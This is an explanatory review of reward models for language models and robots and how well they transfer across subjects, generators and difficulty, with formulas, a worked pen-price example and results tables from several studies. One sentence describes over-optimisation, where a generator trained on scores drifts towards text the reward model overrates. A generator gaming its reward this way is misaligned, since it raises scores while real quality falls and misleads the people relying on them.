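# How well trained reward models work outside the domain they were trained on

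## What reward models are and what it means to leave the training domain

A reward model is trained to score an answer, a reasoning step or a robot's behaviour. Developers of language models and robots use the scores to pick the best of several attempts, or to reinforce good attempts during training. Most reward models learn from a narrow range of material. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on scoring AI systems that analyse data, lists mathematics, computer code and questions about tables among the usual domains for models that score reasoning step by step, with web browsing and software engineering as recent additions. Yet the scores would be most useful where little labelled training data exists, such as for a question of contract law, the output of a newly released language model or a robot arm with an unfamiliar gripper. Whether a reward model still works in such cases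 has to be tested, and the answer may depend on what exactly differs from the training data.

### Why anyone needs a learned scorer

Some tasks don't need a reward model because software can check the result, for example by running a program's tests or comparing the answer to a sum with the answer key. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such tasks with creative writing, open-ended questions and long interactions with software, where several outcomes may be valid and their quality depends on context. Someone has to judge those outcomes, and human judges are too slow and expensive to read everything a model writes.

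Mathematics is only a partial exception, because answer keys exist for training problems but not for new ones, and they cover only the final answer. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) paid human annotators to check the intermediate steps because they had no program that could do this reliably.

A reward model fills these gaps by prediction. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes results that software has checked from results that a model has only predicted. A check works the same way on any input it accepts, but a prediction relies on patterns in the training examples and can go wrong without warning when new work doesn't resemble them.

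Reward models have three main uses. The simplest is choosing among finished answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each school math problem, ranked them with a trained scorer and returned the top one. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions, and the model that writes them is called the generator.

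A reward model can also steer a search while the solution is still being written. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search in which the generator writes N candidate first steps, the reward model scores them, and the search keeps only the best N/M. The generator then writes M possible next steps for each one kept, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions each round and extends each in four ways. A variant in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) lets the generator run up to k steps ahead before the reward model scores the current step. In both versions, the reward model has to score partial solutions, and a bad score early on permanently removes a line of reasoning.

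The third use is training the generator, called the policy in reinforcement learning. The generator produces work, receives the scores as rewards and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) applies this step by step with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Training is the most demanding of the three uses because it changes what the generator writes, and may push it towards text that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N can only pick from what the generator would have written anyway. Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on the score that it keeps rising while real quality falls.

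### Outcome and process reward models

Language models usually write out their reasoning in a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer was right, and gives the whole attempt one score. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps, and scores each step.

The training losses make the difference exact. Let $x$ be a question together with a full solution of $T$ steps, and let $y$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ORM outputs a number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

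$$\ell(f(x), y) = -\left[\,y \log f(x) + (1-y)\log(1-f(x))\,\right]$$

averaged over the training solutions. For a correct solution, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. An ORM does read the whole chain of thought. Only its label is confined to the end, and this leaves a flaw that Cobbe and colleagues pointed out themselves: a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning goes into the training set as correct.

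A PRM has a label $z_t$ for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and predicts it from the question and the steps so far, $x_{1:t}$. In the form that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, set out, the loss for one solution is

$$\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \ell\left(f(x_{1:t}), z_t\right)$$

where $T'$ is the position of the first incorrect step, or simply $T$ if there is none. If a six-step solution first goes wrong at step four, the labels run 1, 1, 1, 0 and the last two steps drop out.

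*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for stopping at the first mistake, which is that "correct" becomes ambiguous after it. A later step may be a valid deduction from a false number. Uesato and colleagues instead labelled every step after the first major mistake incorrect, so their PRM predicts whether the steps so far are correct, and its score for the final step predicts whether the whole solution is correct. A PRM trained only on labels up to the first error has seen no labels for later steps, so its scores there are extrapolation.

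Both kinds come in two forms. A discriminative reward model outputs its score directly. A generative reward model writes out a check of the work and then gives a verdict, typically the word "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to those two words:

$$f(x) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Lee and colleagues sample several checks of the same solution and average the results. To train a model to write such checks, developers need written examples, which hardly any of them already have. They usually have an existing language model write the examples and keep only those whose verdict matches the known label. *ScalePRM* (2025) specifies formats that range from a verdict on the final answer alone to a written reason before the verdict on every step.

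An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model, or a vision-language model if the work includes images, that is prompted to assess work but has not been trained as a reward model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) groups prompted judges with trained generative reward models because both produce written criticism. They need to be separated when studying transfer, because a trained reward model has a definite training domain outside which it can be tested, while a judge has only whatever its general training covered, which outsiders often cannot inspect.

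The reward models familiar from chatbots are another type, which learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for a preferred item $u$ and a rejected item $v$ as $-\log \sigma(f(u) - f(v))$, where $f$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. This score ranks responses by preference, whereas an ORM or PRM as defined above estimates whether something is correct.

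### Where step labels come from

An ORM's labels are cheap wherever an answer key exists. Step labels are harder to get, and there are three main sources.

The first source of step labels is people. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, were the first to collect these labels on a large scale. Their annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. Annotators have to understand the subject, and people who can do this are harder to find for medicine than for algebra.

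The second source is sampling. *Math-Shepherd* labels a step by having a language model continue from that point many times and calculating the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets 0.75. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a cruder rule that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

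These numbers measure something slightly different from human labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) treats training on them as training a value model, which predicts the chance of finishing correctly. Human labels record whether the step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The two measures can therefore differ when a correct step doesn't help solve the problem, or when the continuations repair an incorrect one.

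Sampling also gets less reliable when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a question has ten options and the continuations pick among them at random. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one picks the right option is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, so the cruder rule would label more than half of worthless steps as correct. This is a problem for multiple-choice questions in law or history, but hardly for questions with open numerical answers.

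The third source is a language model that reads the solution and marks the steps. Zeng and colleagues gave a large model the reference answer and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, then asked it to find the earliest error. They labelled the steps before the error as correct and the faulty step as wrong, and discarded the later steps. This method needs neither annotators nor thousands of continuations, and it works in any subject the labelling model can follow. Sampling and marking by a language model are both called automatic labelling. Both produce some wrong labels, and a PRM trained on them can learn those errors.

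### From step scores to a chosen answer

A PRM returns a list of scores, and selection needs a single number. Write $p_1, \dots, p_k$ for the step scores of a solution $S$ with $k$ steps. Zeng and colleagues use three ways of combining them:

$$A_{\min}(S) = \min_i p_i \qquad A_{\text{last}}(S) = p_k \qquad A_{\text{avg}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Taking the minimum of the step scores rates a solution by its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the scores. If each score is the probability that its step is right given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is right.

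Now take $N$ solutions $S_1, \dots, S_N$ with final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and let $A$ be any of these combined scores. Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring solution:

$$a_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\max_i A(S_i)$$

Majority voting ignores the reward model and returns the commonest answer. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

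Weighted majority voting lets each vote count by its reward score:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]\, A(S_i)$$

Weighted voting therefore combines two kinds of evidence about an answer, how often the generator produces it and how highly the reward model scores it. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also analyses it this way.

An invented example shows how far these rules can part. Pens cost 2 pounds for a pack of three. Mia buys 12 pens and pays with a 10-pound note. How much change does she get? The right answer is 2 pounds. A generator writes four solutions of three steps each:

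- Solution A: twelve pens make four packs; four packs cost 8 pounds; the answer is 8.
- Solution B: one pen costs two thirds of a pound; twelve pens cost 8 pounds; the answer is 8.
- Solution C: 10 pounds would buy five packs; Mia takes four, one fewer; so she gets back the price of one pack, 2.
- Solution D: twelve pens make four packs; four packs cost 6 pounds; 10 minus 6 is 4.

Suppose a PRM gives these scores:

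| Solution | Step scores | Final answer | Minimum | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.15, 0.70, 0.50 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.75, 0.70, 0.80 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Majority voting returns 8, with two votes against one each for 2 and 4. The other methods give the following:

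| Combined score | Best-of-N returns | Weighted totals for 8, 2 and 4 | Weighted voting returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2 (solution C) | 0.65, 0.70, 0.20 | 2 |
| Last step | 4 (solution D) | 1.00, 0.80, 0.95 | 8 |
| Average | 8 (solution A) | 1.25, 0.75, 0.70 | 8 |

Scoring by the last step selects solution D, because its subtraction is valid given the false 6. Averaging selects solution A, because its two sound steps outweigh its answer to the wrong question. (The product also selects A, at 0.45 against 0.42 for C.) Only the minimum selects the right answer, solution C, but the scores here are made up to show the differences. If the PRM had wrongly given one step of C a 0.3, as it wrongly gave 0.15 to the true first step of solution B, the minimum would have rejected C too. Under the minimum, a single mistaken low score is enough to reject a correct solution, and a long solution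 has more steps at which one can occur.

### What can change

"Outside the training domain" covers several different changes, and a reward model that survives one of them may fail under another.

A change of subject matter or task is a domain shift, as when a PRM trained on algebra scores answers about philosophy. Difficulty can also change while the subject stays the same. Uesato and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and also tested on pre-algebra questions from MATH, a harder collection. Harder problems may require methods the reward model has never scored, and the generator's mistakes on them may be subtler.

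In a generator shift, the questions stay the same but a different model writes the answers, with its own style and typical errors. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained reward models on solutions by one language model and had them score solutions by four others.

Length often changes with the generator but should be considered separately. Reasoning models, language models trained to write long chains of thought, may go back and fix an error. The convention of discarding everything after the first mistake ignores these corrections. Format also matters, because splitting the same reasoning in different places gives a PRM different steps to score. Zeng and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, split at blank lines, while Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on its own line.

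In practice, these changes occur together. When an off-the-shelf mathematics PRM scores a new model's answers to law questions, both the subject and the model writing the answers are new. If the PRM does badly, we can't tell from that result alone which change caused it, so a fair experiment has to hold one of them fixed.

For robot reward models, the domain can change in other ways. Many of these models take a written instruction and camera images and estimate whether the robot has succeeded or how much progress it has made. The task may be new, such as pouring after training on folding. The scene may have different objects, lighting or clutter. The camera may be in a different position, where the gripper can block its view of the contact that determines success. The embodiment, which is the robot's physical form, including its arms, grippers and cameras, may also differ. These changes also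 tend to occur together, because a robot in another laboratory usually has a different table and camera mount.

### Why gain over majority voting is the fairer measure

Raw accuracy after selection is a poor measure of a reward model because it depends mostly on the generator. Suppose majority voting gets 75 of 100 biology questions and 40 of 100 law questions right, and selecting answers with a reward model raises those figures to 76 and 46. The reward model adds six right answers in law and only one in biology, even though the final accuracy is much higher in biology.

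Zeng and colleagues therefore report the difference between weighted and plain majority voting. Both methods use the same sampled solutions, so the difference comes from the reward model's scores. Majority voting is also a strong baseline. It needs only the samples that best-of-N already requires, so a reward model that cannot beat it is not worth using to select answers.

The selection rule affects how to read the result. If a reward model gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would be the same as majority voting, so the gain would be zero. Best-of-N would pick a solution at random, and would usually be less accurate than majority voting on questions where the majority tends to be right. A reward model can therefore show a small gain under weighted voting even if its scores are nearly worthless on their own.

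A reward model can beat majority voting only on questions where the majority answer is wrong and some sampled solution is right. The share of such questions varies by subject, so a two-point gain may be most of the possible improvement or very little of it. Voting also requires final answers that match exactly, as Uesato and colleagues noted, which rules out essays and proofs. Robot tasks usually have no final answers to vote on, so researchers have to compare the reward model's scores with human judgements or with how often the robot succeeds.

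Researchers disagree about what to do when a reward model is used outside its training domain. Some think step-by-step supervision transfers, because a step that doesn't follow from the previous one is much the same error in chemistry as in algebra. Others think a process reward model (PRM) transfers only if its training data covered many subjects. A third group distrusts step labels outside mathematics and considers it safer to supervise by the final outcome. A fourth would replace the specially trained scorer with a general-purpose model, arguing that it has already learned from far more subjects than any reward model's training set covers.

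## The case that step-by-step supervision transfers

People who expect step-by-step supervision to transfer start from the extra information in step labels. Suppose a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer. An ORM has to infer which step was wrong by comparing the solution with thousands of others, whereas a PRM's labels identify that step. If the first error is equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps, the step labels add $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, to the information in the outcome label. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information.

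Lightman and colleagues believe their PRM did better because the ORM has difficulty with credit assignment. This difficulty is greatest on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains a mistake somewhere, so learning that one more attempt failed adds little information.

An ORM that can't locate errors may rely on other clues that don't transfer. For example, competition problems often have small whole numbers as answers, so an ORM could improve on algebra by scoring 7 above 7.03, which would be useless in chemistry. A PRM has to identify the step where a minus sign disappears or a conclusion goes further than its premises allow, and those are mistakes in any subject. On this view, a PRM trained on mathematics has learned to check reasoning in general.

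In mathematics, there is good evidence that the advantage of step-by-step supervision comes from the labels themselves. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label training solutions for smaller reward models, which let them vary the labels while keeping the solutions the same. Reward models trained on step labels selected solutions better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested.

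### New exams and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues also took their large reward models, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's GPT-4, outside the MATH collection. They used recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for university credit, and two papers from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The exams came out after OpenAI had assembled the pretraining data, so the models were very unlikely to have seen the questions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question, and the reward models picked the best by best-of-N:

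| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(Lightman and colleagues give the total as 224 in their text, but the counts in their table add up to 234.)

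The PRM beat majority voting on every exam, while the ORM fell below it on all three AP exams, as the credit-assignment argument predicts. But most of the PRM's lead over majority voting comes from mathematics. Of the roughly 27 questions in that lead, 17 are AMC problems and three are calculus. The other seven come from the 105 physics and chemistry questions.

Differences in training data also confound the comparison with the ORM. The ORM's training set was ten times larger and shared no solutions with the PRM's. The PRM's annotators had worked mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly, and such convincing mistakes may be especially useful for training. The smaller models, which were trained on identical solutions, would have made a fairer comparison, but Lightman and colleagues report the exam results only for the large pair. They claim only that the PRM tolerates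 a modest shift, and say that how well it works beyond mathematics is unknown.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on easier math problems transfers to harder ones. They trained generators and reward models on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, which grades its problems from 1 to 5, and tested them on levels 4 and 5. The split was meant to imitate a future in which people can check only the easier work of an AI system. Weighted voting with these reward models beat majority voting, and by a wider margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. This transfer has limits, since PRMs score lower on Olympiad problems than on school problems in ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step.

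Sun and colleagues also used a PRM trained on easy problems as the reward in reinforcement learning. One generator was trained on problems of all levels and rewarded for correct final answers on all of them. It solved 10.7% of the hard test problems. Another was trained on the same problems with the PRM's scores and the answers to only the easy ones, and it solved 14.9%. But a third generator, trained only on easy problems and without a PRM, solved 14.1%, so adding both the PRM and the hard training problems gained about two test problems.

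A more serious difficulty for the case is that ORMs transferred to harder problems nearly as well as PRMs. PRMs were only slightly ahead on levels 4 and 5, and a reward model trained on both kinds of label beat either. To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the ORM's scores and found that they agreed more with the PRM's scores than with the final-answer labels the ORM had been trained to predict. The ORM had apparently learned to recognise faulty steps without step labels, as Uesato and colleagues had found earlier on school word problems. Sun and colleagues concluded that transfer from easy to hard problems doesn't depend on step labels. They also trained an ORM on introductory programming problems, and it improved selection on harder ones. Step labels may still make errors easier to learn, as the credit-assignment argument holds, but an ORM with enough examples seems able to learn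 many of the same errors.

### Code, formal logic and physics

More recent experiments move further from competition mathematics. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from the language model Qwen2.5-72B. Each PRM then chose among programs by three generators on four code benchmarks. Averaged over the four, the percentages of problems solved were:

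| Generator | Single program | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM beat majority voting in 11 of the 12 pairings of generator and benchmark. It also beat the code PRM in eight pairings and tied with it in two. This is the best evidence so far that step-by-step supervision transfers, because majority voting is the right baseline and the comparison with the code PRM shows that little was lost by training on mathematics instead of code.

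Some of the margin may have other causes. Two programs that do the same thing rarely have identical text, so majority voting is probably a weaker baseline for code than for math. The math training labels were also filtered to keep only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error, so they may have been cleaner than the code labels. The gain over voting shrinks from 4.7 points with the weakest generator to 1.1 with QwQ, a reasoning model.

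Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, tried a purer form of the idea. Their method, FoVer, gets its step labels from software that checks logic. Take the premises $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$, and suppose a language model writes the step "from $B$ and $A \to B$, conclude $C$". A program called Z3 tests whether the premises of that step could be true while its conclusion is false:

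$$B \land (\neg A \lor B) \land \neg C$$

They could, with $B$ true and $C$ false, so the step gets the label "incorrect". It should have used $B \to C$. For formal proofs of school mathematics problems, a second program, Isabelle, checks one step at a time and assumes the others are correct. A step after a mistake therefore still gets a meaningful label, whereas the usual method stops at the first error.

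Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 40,000 labelled steps in formal notation, half of them wrong. They then tested the models on reasoning in ordinary English, choosing from seven solutions the one whose lowest-scoring step scored highest. Some tests were informal versions of the training tasks. On four collections of mathematics problems, training raised average accuracy from 53.0% to 54.7% with Llama and from 64.8% to 66.2% with Qwen. Other tests differed more from the training tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or finding a free slot in somebody's day. In one scheduling problem, a solution scheduled a visit to an art show from 11am to 2pm, although a witness had seen the visitor at the office at that time. Llama gave the faulty step a score of 0.94 before training and 0.06 afterwards.

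Kamoi and colleagues think process reward models (PRMs) transfer well from symbols to prose because they answer "correct" or "incorrect" in both cases, whereas a model that learns to write formal proofs may carry the notation over into its ordinary writing. Their main comparisons leave out majority voting, so the results show that the trained PRMs improve on an untrained scorer, but not whether they improve on majority voting.

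In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues tested a generative PRM called ThinkPRM. They had a reasoning model write checks of mathematical solutions, kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step (about 8,000 labels in all), and fine-tuned other reasoning models on them. They mainly compared ThinkPRM with a discriminative PRM built from the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels in the human-labelled dataset. ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions, or roughly seven questions, and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems, or roughly nine problems. However, the discriminative PRM's accuracy on physics dropped sharply when the number of sampled solutions reached 32. If it fell below the accuracy of simple voting, these leads overstate how much ThinkPRM would improve on voting.

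### How much the base model already knew

All these reward models started as language models pretrained on text about physics, programming and logic. Their success in a new subject may therefore come mostly from pretraining rather than from the step labels. Kamoi and colleagues tested for this by having the same model score the same solutions without PRM training. They also tested five existing PRMs trained on mathematics, one of which was also trained on code. The table gives accuracy on the tasks furthest from their training data. The middle column covers non-mathematical exam questions, and the last covers puzzles about schedules, shuffled objects and alphabetical order.

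| Scorer | Does one sentence follow from another? | Exam questions | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (Mistral solutions) | 52.2 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (DeepSeek solutions) | 50.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama, formal logic and proofs (FoVer) | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, mathematics (human labels) | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
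| Qwen, mathematics and code | 55.2 | 58.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen, mathematics (automatic labels) | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, formal logic and proofs (FoVer) | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

Step labels clearly helped Llama on two of the three kinds of task but hardly helped Qwen. None of FoVer's gains over untrained Qwen is statistically significant, and the three other Qwen PRMs did slightly worse than the untrained model on sentences and puzzles. Only the PRM with human labels gained significantly, by four points on the exam questions.

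The benefit also seems to shrink as the base model improves. Across five tests, FoVer training raised Llama's average from 75.3% to 80.8%, but raised the newer Qwen 3 4B's average only from 86.5% to 87.2%. The stronger model had less room to improve, and it may already have been able to judge steps, which is much of what a weaker model learns from the training.

Chen and colleagues' table includes neither an untrained Qwen2.5-72B nor an ORM as a control, so it can't separate the effect of mathematical step labels from the knowledge of programming already in the 72-billion-parameter base model. This is a concern because Khalifa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM struggled on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues' much larger mathematics PRM beat majority voting by seven points with their smallest generator. The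 two PRMs also had different training data, but the contrast is what we'd expect if the knowledge of programming came from the base model.

ThinkPRM also casts doubt on the idea that the step labels carried the skill into physics, because the PRM trained on 712,000 of them did not beat the one trained on 8,000. Writing out a check probably lets the model use physics that it learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning mostly fixed how the models went about checking. When prompted as judges, the base models often got stuck in loops, solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or never reached a readable verdict, and most of them did this much less after training. The step labels still mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues selected training checks by the verdict on the final answer alone, they had almost twice as many checks but got a clearly worse PRM, although they made that comparison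 only on mathematics. Writing out the checks doesn't guarantee transfer either, since Lee and colleagues found a generative PRM weak across 14 subject areas.

### From code to law and history

Chen and colleagues' result shows that a PRM can be useful on a kind of work its step labels didn't cover, but not that it recognises errors in general. They measured how similarly a language model processes different answers, and found that the solutions picked by the mathematics PRM and the programs picked by the code PRM resembled each other more than unselected ones did. In one of their examples, passages where the writer stops to reconsider got higher scores. A preference for solutions that include double-checking could help in both subjects, because careful solutions are more often right. It's unclear whether this preference would help with a history essay, since a writer can reconsider at length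 and still get the facts wrong.

Code is also similar to mathematics. In both, the rules are exact, and most of the information needed to check a step is in the problem and the solution. For example, a reader can tell that a loop stops one item too early from the program and the task description alone. Checking a history answer can require outside knowledge. Suppose one step says, "Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1832, so British farmers faced free competition from foreign grain throughout the 1830s." The conclusion follows well enough from the premise, but the repeal came in 1846. A PRM can catch this error only if it knows the date, which it can't learn from labelled algebra steps. Checking legal reasoning likewise requires knowledge of statutes and precedents, which also differ between countries.

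The Llama results in the table above fit this distinction. FoVer helped on questions that contained everything needed to answer them, but accuracy dropped by two points on exam questions, which require outside knowledge. The Qwen results don't fit, because accuracy improved most on the exam questions, so the idea remains plausible but unproven.

Subjects also differ in what counts as an error. Kamoi and colleagues gave their Llama PRM a solution that rounds 245/45 to 5.44 while finding a whole number. The rounding is harmless, and untrained Llama scored the step 1.00, but after training on formal proofs the score fell to 0.68, which could keep the solution from being chosen under the minimum rule. Legal and historical arguments consist largely of steps that are reasonable but not strictly provable, such as inferring a person's intention from a letter. A scorer that applies the standards of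 formal proof to these steps might mark down good arguments as well as bad ones.

There is no settled theory that would fill the gap. *VeriBound* (2026) takes up the question of why labels from formal verification should help with reasoning that nobody can formally verify. One of its results limits the accuracy lost in choosing among $K$ solutions to

$$K \cdot \epsilon \cdot (1-p)^{K-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the PRM's error rate on single steps and $p$ is the share of solutions that are correct to begin with. Applying this formula to contract law requires a value of $\epsilon$ for legal reasoning, and a low error rate on algebra or Python is no substitute for measuring it there. Zeng and colleagues did test PRMs trained on mathematics in law, history and other subjects, and found that they performed poorly.

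## The case that only broader training data makes reward models transfer

The poor results in law and history support the view that training a PRM on mathematics teaches it to check only mathematics. The labelled errors in its training data are mistakes such as misapplied formulas and miscounted cases. A typical error in a law answer is applying the wrong rule to the facts, and a medical answer may name the wrong vitamin. A PRM trained without labelled examples of these errors won't necessarily score them low. The remedy would be to train on labelled work from many subjects.

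Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found early signs of this. They trained reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. Only the PRMs had step labels, which were made by sampling continuations and covered only the mathematics. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers. The PRMs beat the ORMs at both sizes on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The smaller PRM also beat its ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, but lost on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger PRM won on GPQA and lost on LiveCodeBench.

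A result that flips with model size looks more like noise than transfer. Hou and colleagues concluded that developers need step labels for every task they care about, and later used only ORMs to train generators. They also found that variety helped within mathematics, where a training set of a given size worked better with more questions and fewer solutions to each. Even Chen and colleagues, whose mathematics PRM did well on code, report that diverse training data make a significant difference to PRMs.

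### Mathematics PRMs in 14 subjects

The main evidence comes from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories, most with about ten options. Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions from each category and dropped 41 duplicates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, wrote the solutions. The table shows the accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions per question, then the points each PRM added when each solution's vote was weighted by its lowest step score.

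Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was among the best publicly available mathematics PRMs at the time. Zeng and colleagues made LlamaPRM800K by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. They then trained LlamaPRM800K further on all 14 subjects to produce VersaPRM.

| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
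| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
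| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | +0.71 | +1.10 | +3.68 |

(The bottom row doesn't quite match the average of the subjects above it, perhaps because it comes from a separate random draw of solutions.)

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 4.80 points in mathematics and 0.71 points across all other subjects. Its 0.20-point gain in history is about a third of one question. Outside mathematics, it did best in physics, chemistry, business and engineering, presumably because many of those questions involve calculation.

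Zeng and colleagues' best-of-N results are more informative than their weighted voting results, because weighted voting can hide the fact that a model's scores are nearly worthless. With best-of-N, the publicly available mathematics PRMs did not beat majority voting in subjects close to mathematics or in those further away, while VersaPRM beat it in both groups.

### Making step labels for law and philosophy

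To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues took 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, up to 500 per subject, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. They discarded solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, which left 84,098. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then looked for the first incorrect step in each solution, which it did well only when given the reference answer. It found an error in 47,163 solutions and none in 36,935. Labelling stopped at the first error, so each faulty solution supplies exactly one incorrect step, and just under 10% of the 487,380 labelled steps are incorrect.

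Zeng and colleagues checked the labels of 90 solutions by hand, reading one solution that the labelling model had passed and two that it had failed for each of 30 questions. They agreed with 83% of the passes and 70% of the failures. They weighted these rates by the number of passed and failed solutions and estimated that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels. They put the accuracy of the human-labelled mathematics data at around 80%, so the automatic labels may be nearly as good. But with a sample of only 90 solutions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 83% because of sampling error alone.

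Some of the labelling errors may also be systematic. The labelling model had instructions to mark a step bad if checking it would take extensive effort, with obscure references given as an example. That rule makes sense for a rambling algebra solution, but a correct step in law or history may depend on a little-known case or treaty, and the PRM would learn to mark it down. Averaging over more data doesn't remove systematic errors.

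Zeng and colleagues also had the 70-billion-parameter model rewrite correct steps to include errors such as a contradiction, a false fact or a misreading of the question. This produced 73,829 more incorrect steps, but training on them brought no significant overall improvement.

### What the extra subjects changed

VersaPRM gained more than either mathematics PRM in every subject. Its largest gain was 7.93 points in law, or between 11 and 12 questions out of 145. Zeng and colleagues report in their abstract that Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.3 points in law, but their table shows a gain of 0.35 for that model and 1.31 for the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, so VersaPRM's lead over Qwen is larger than in the abstract. In history, VersaPRM gained about two questions out of 150, which could easily be chance.

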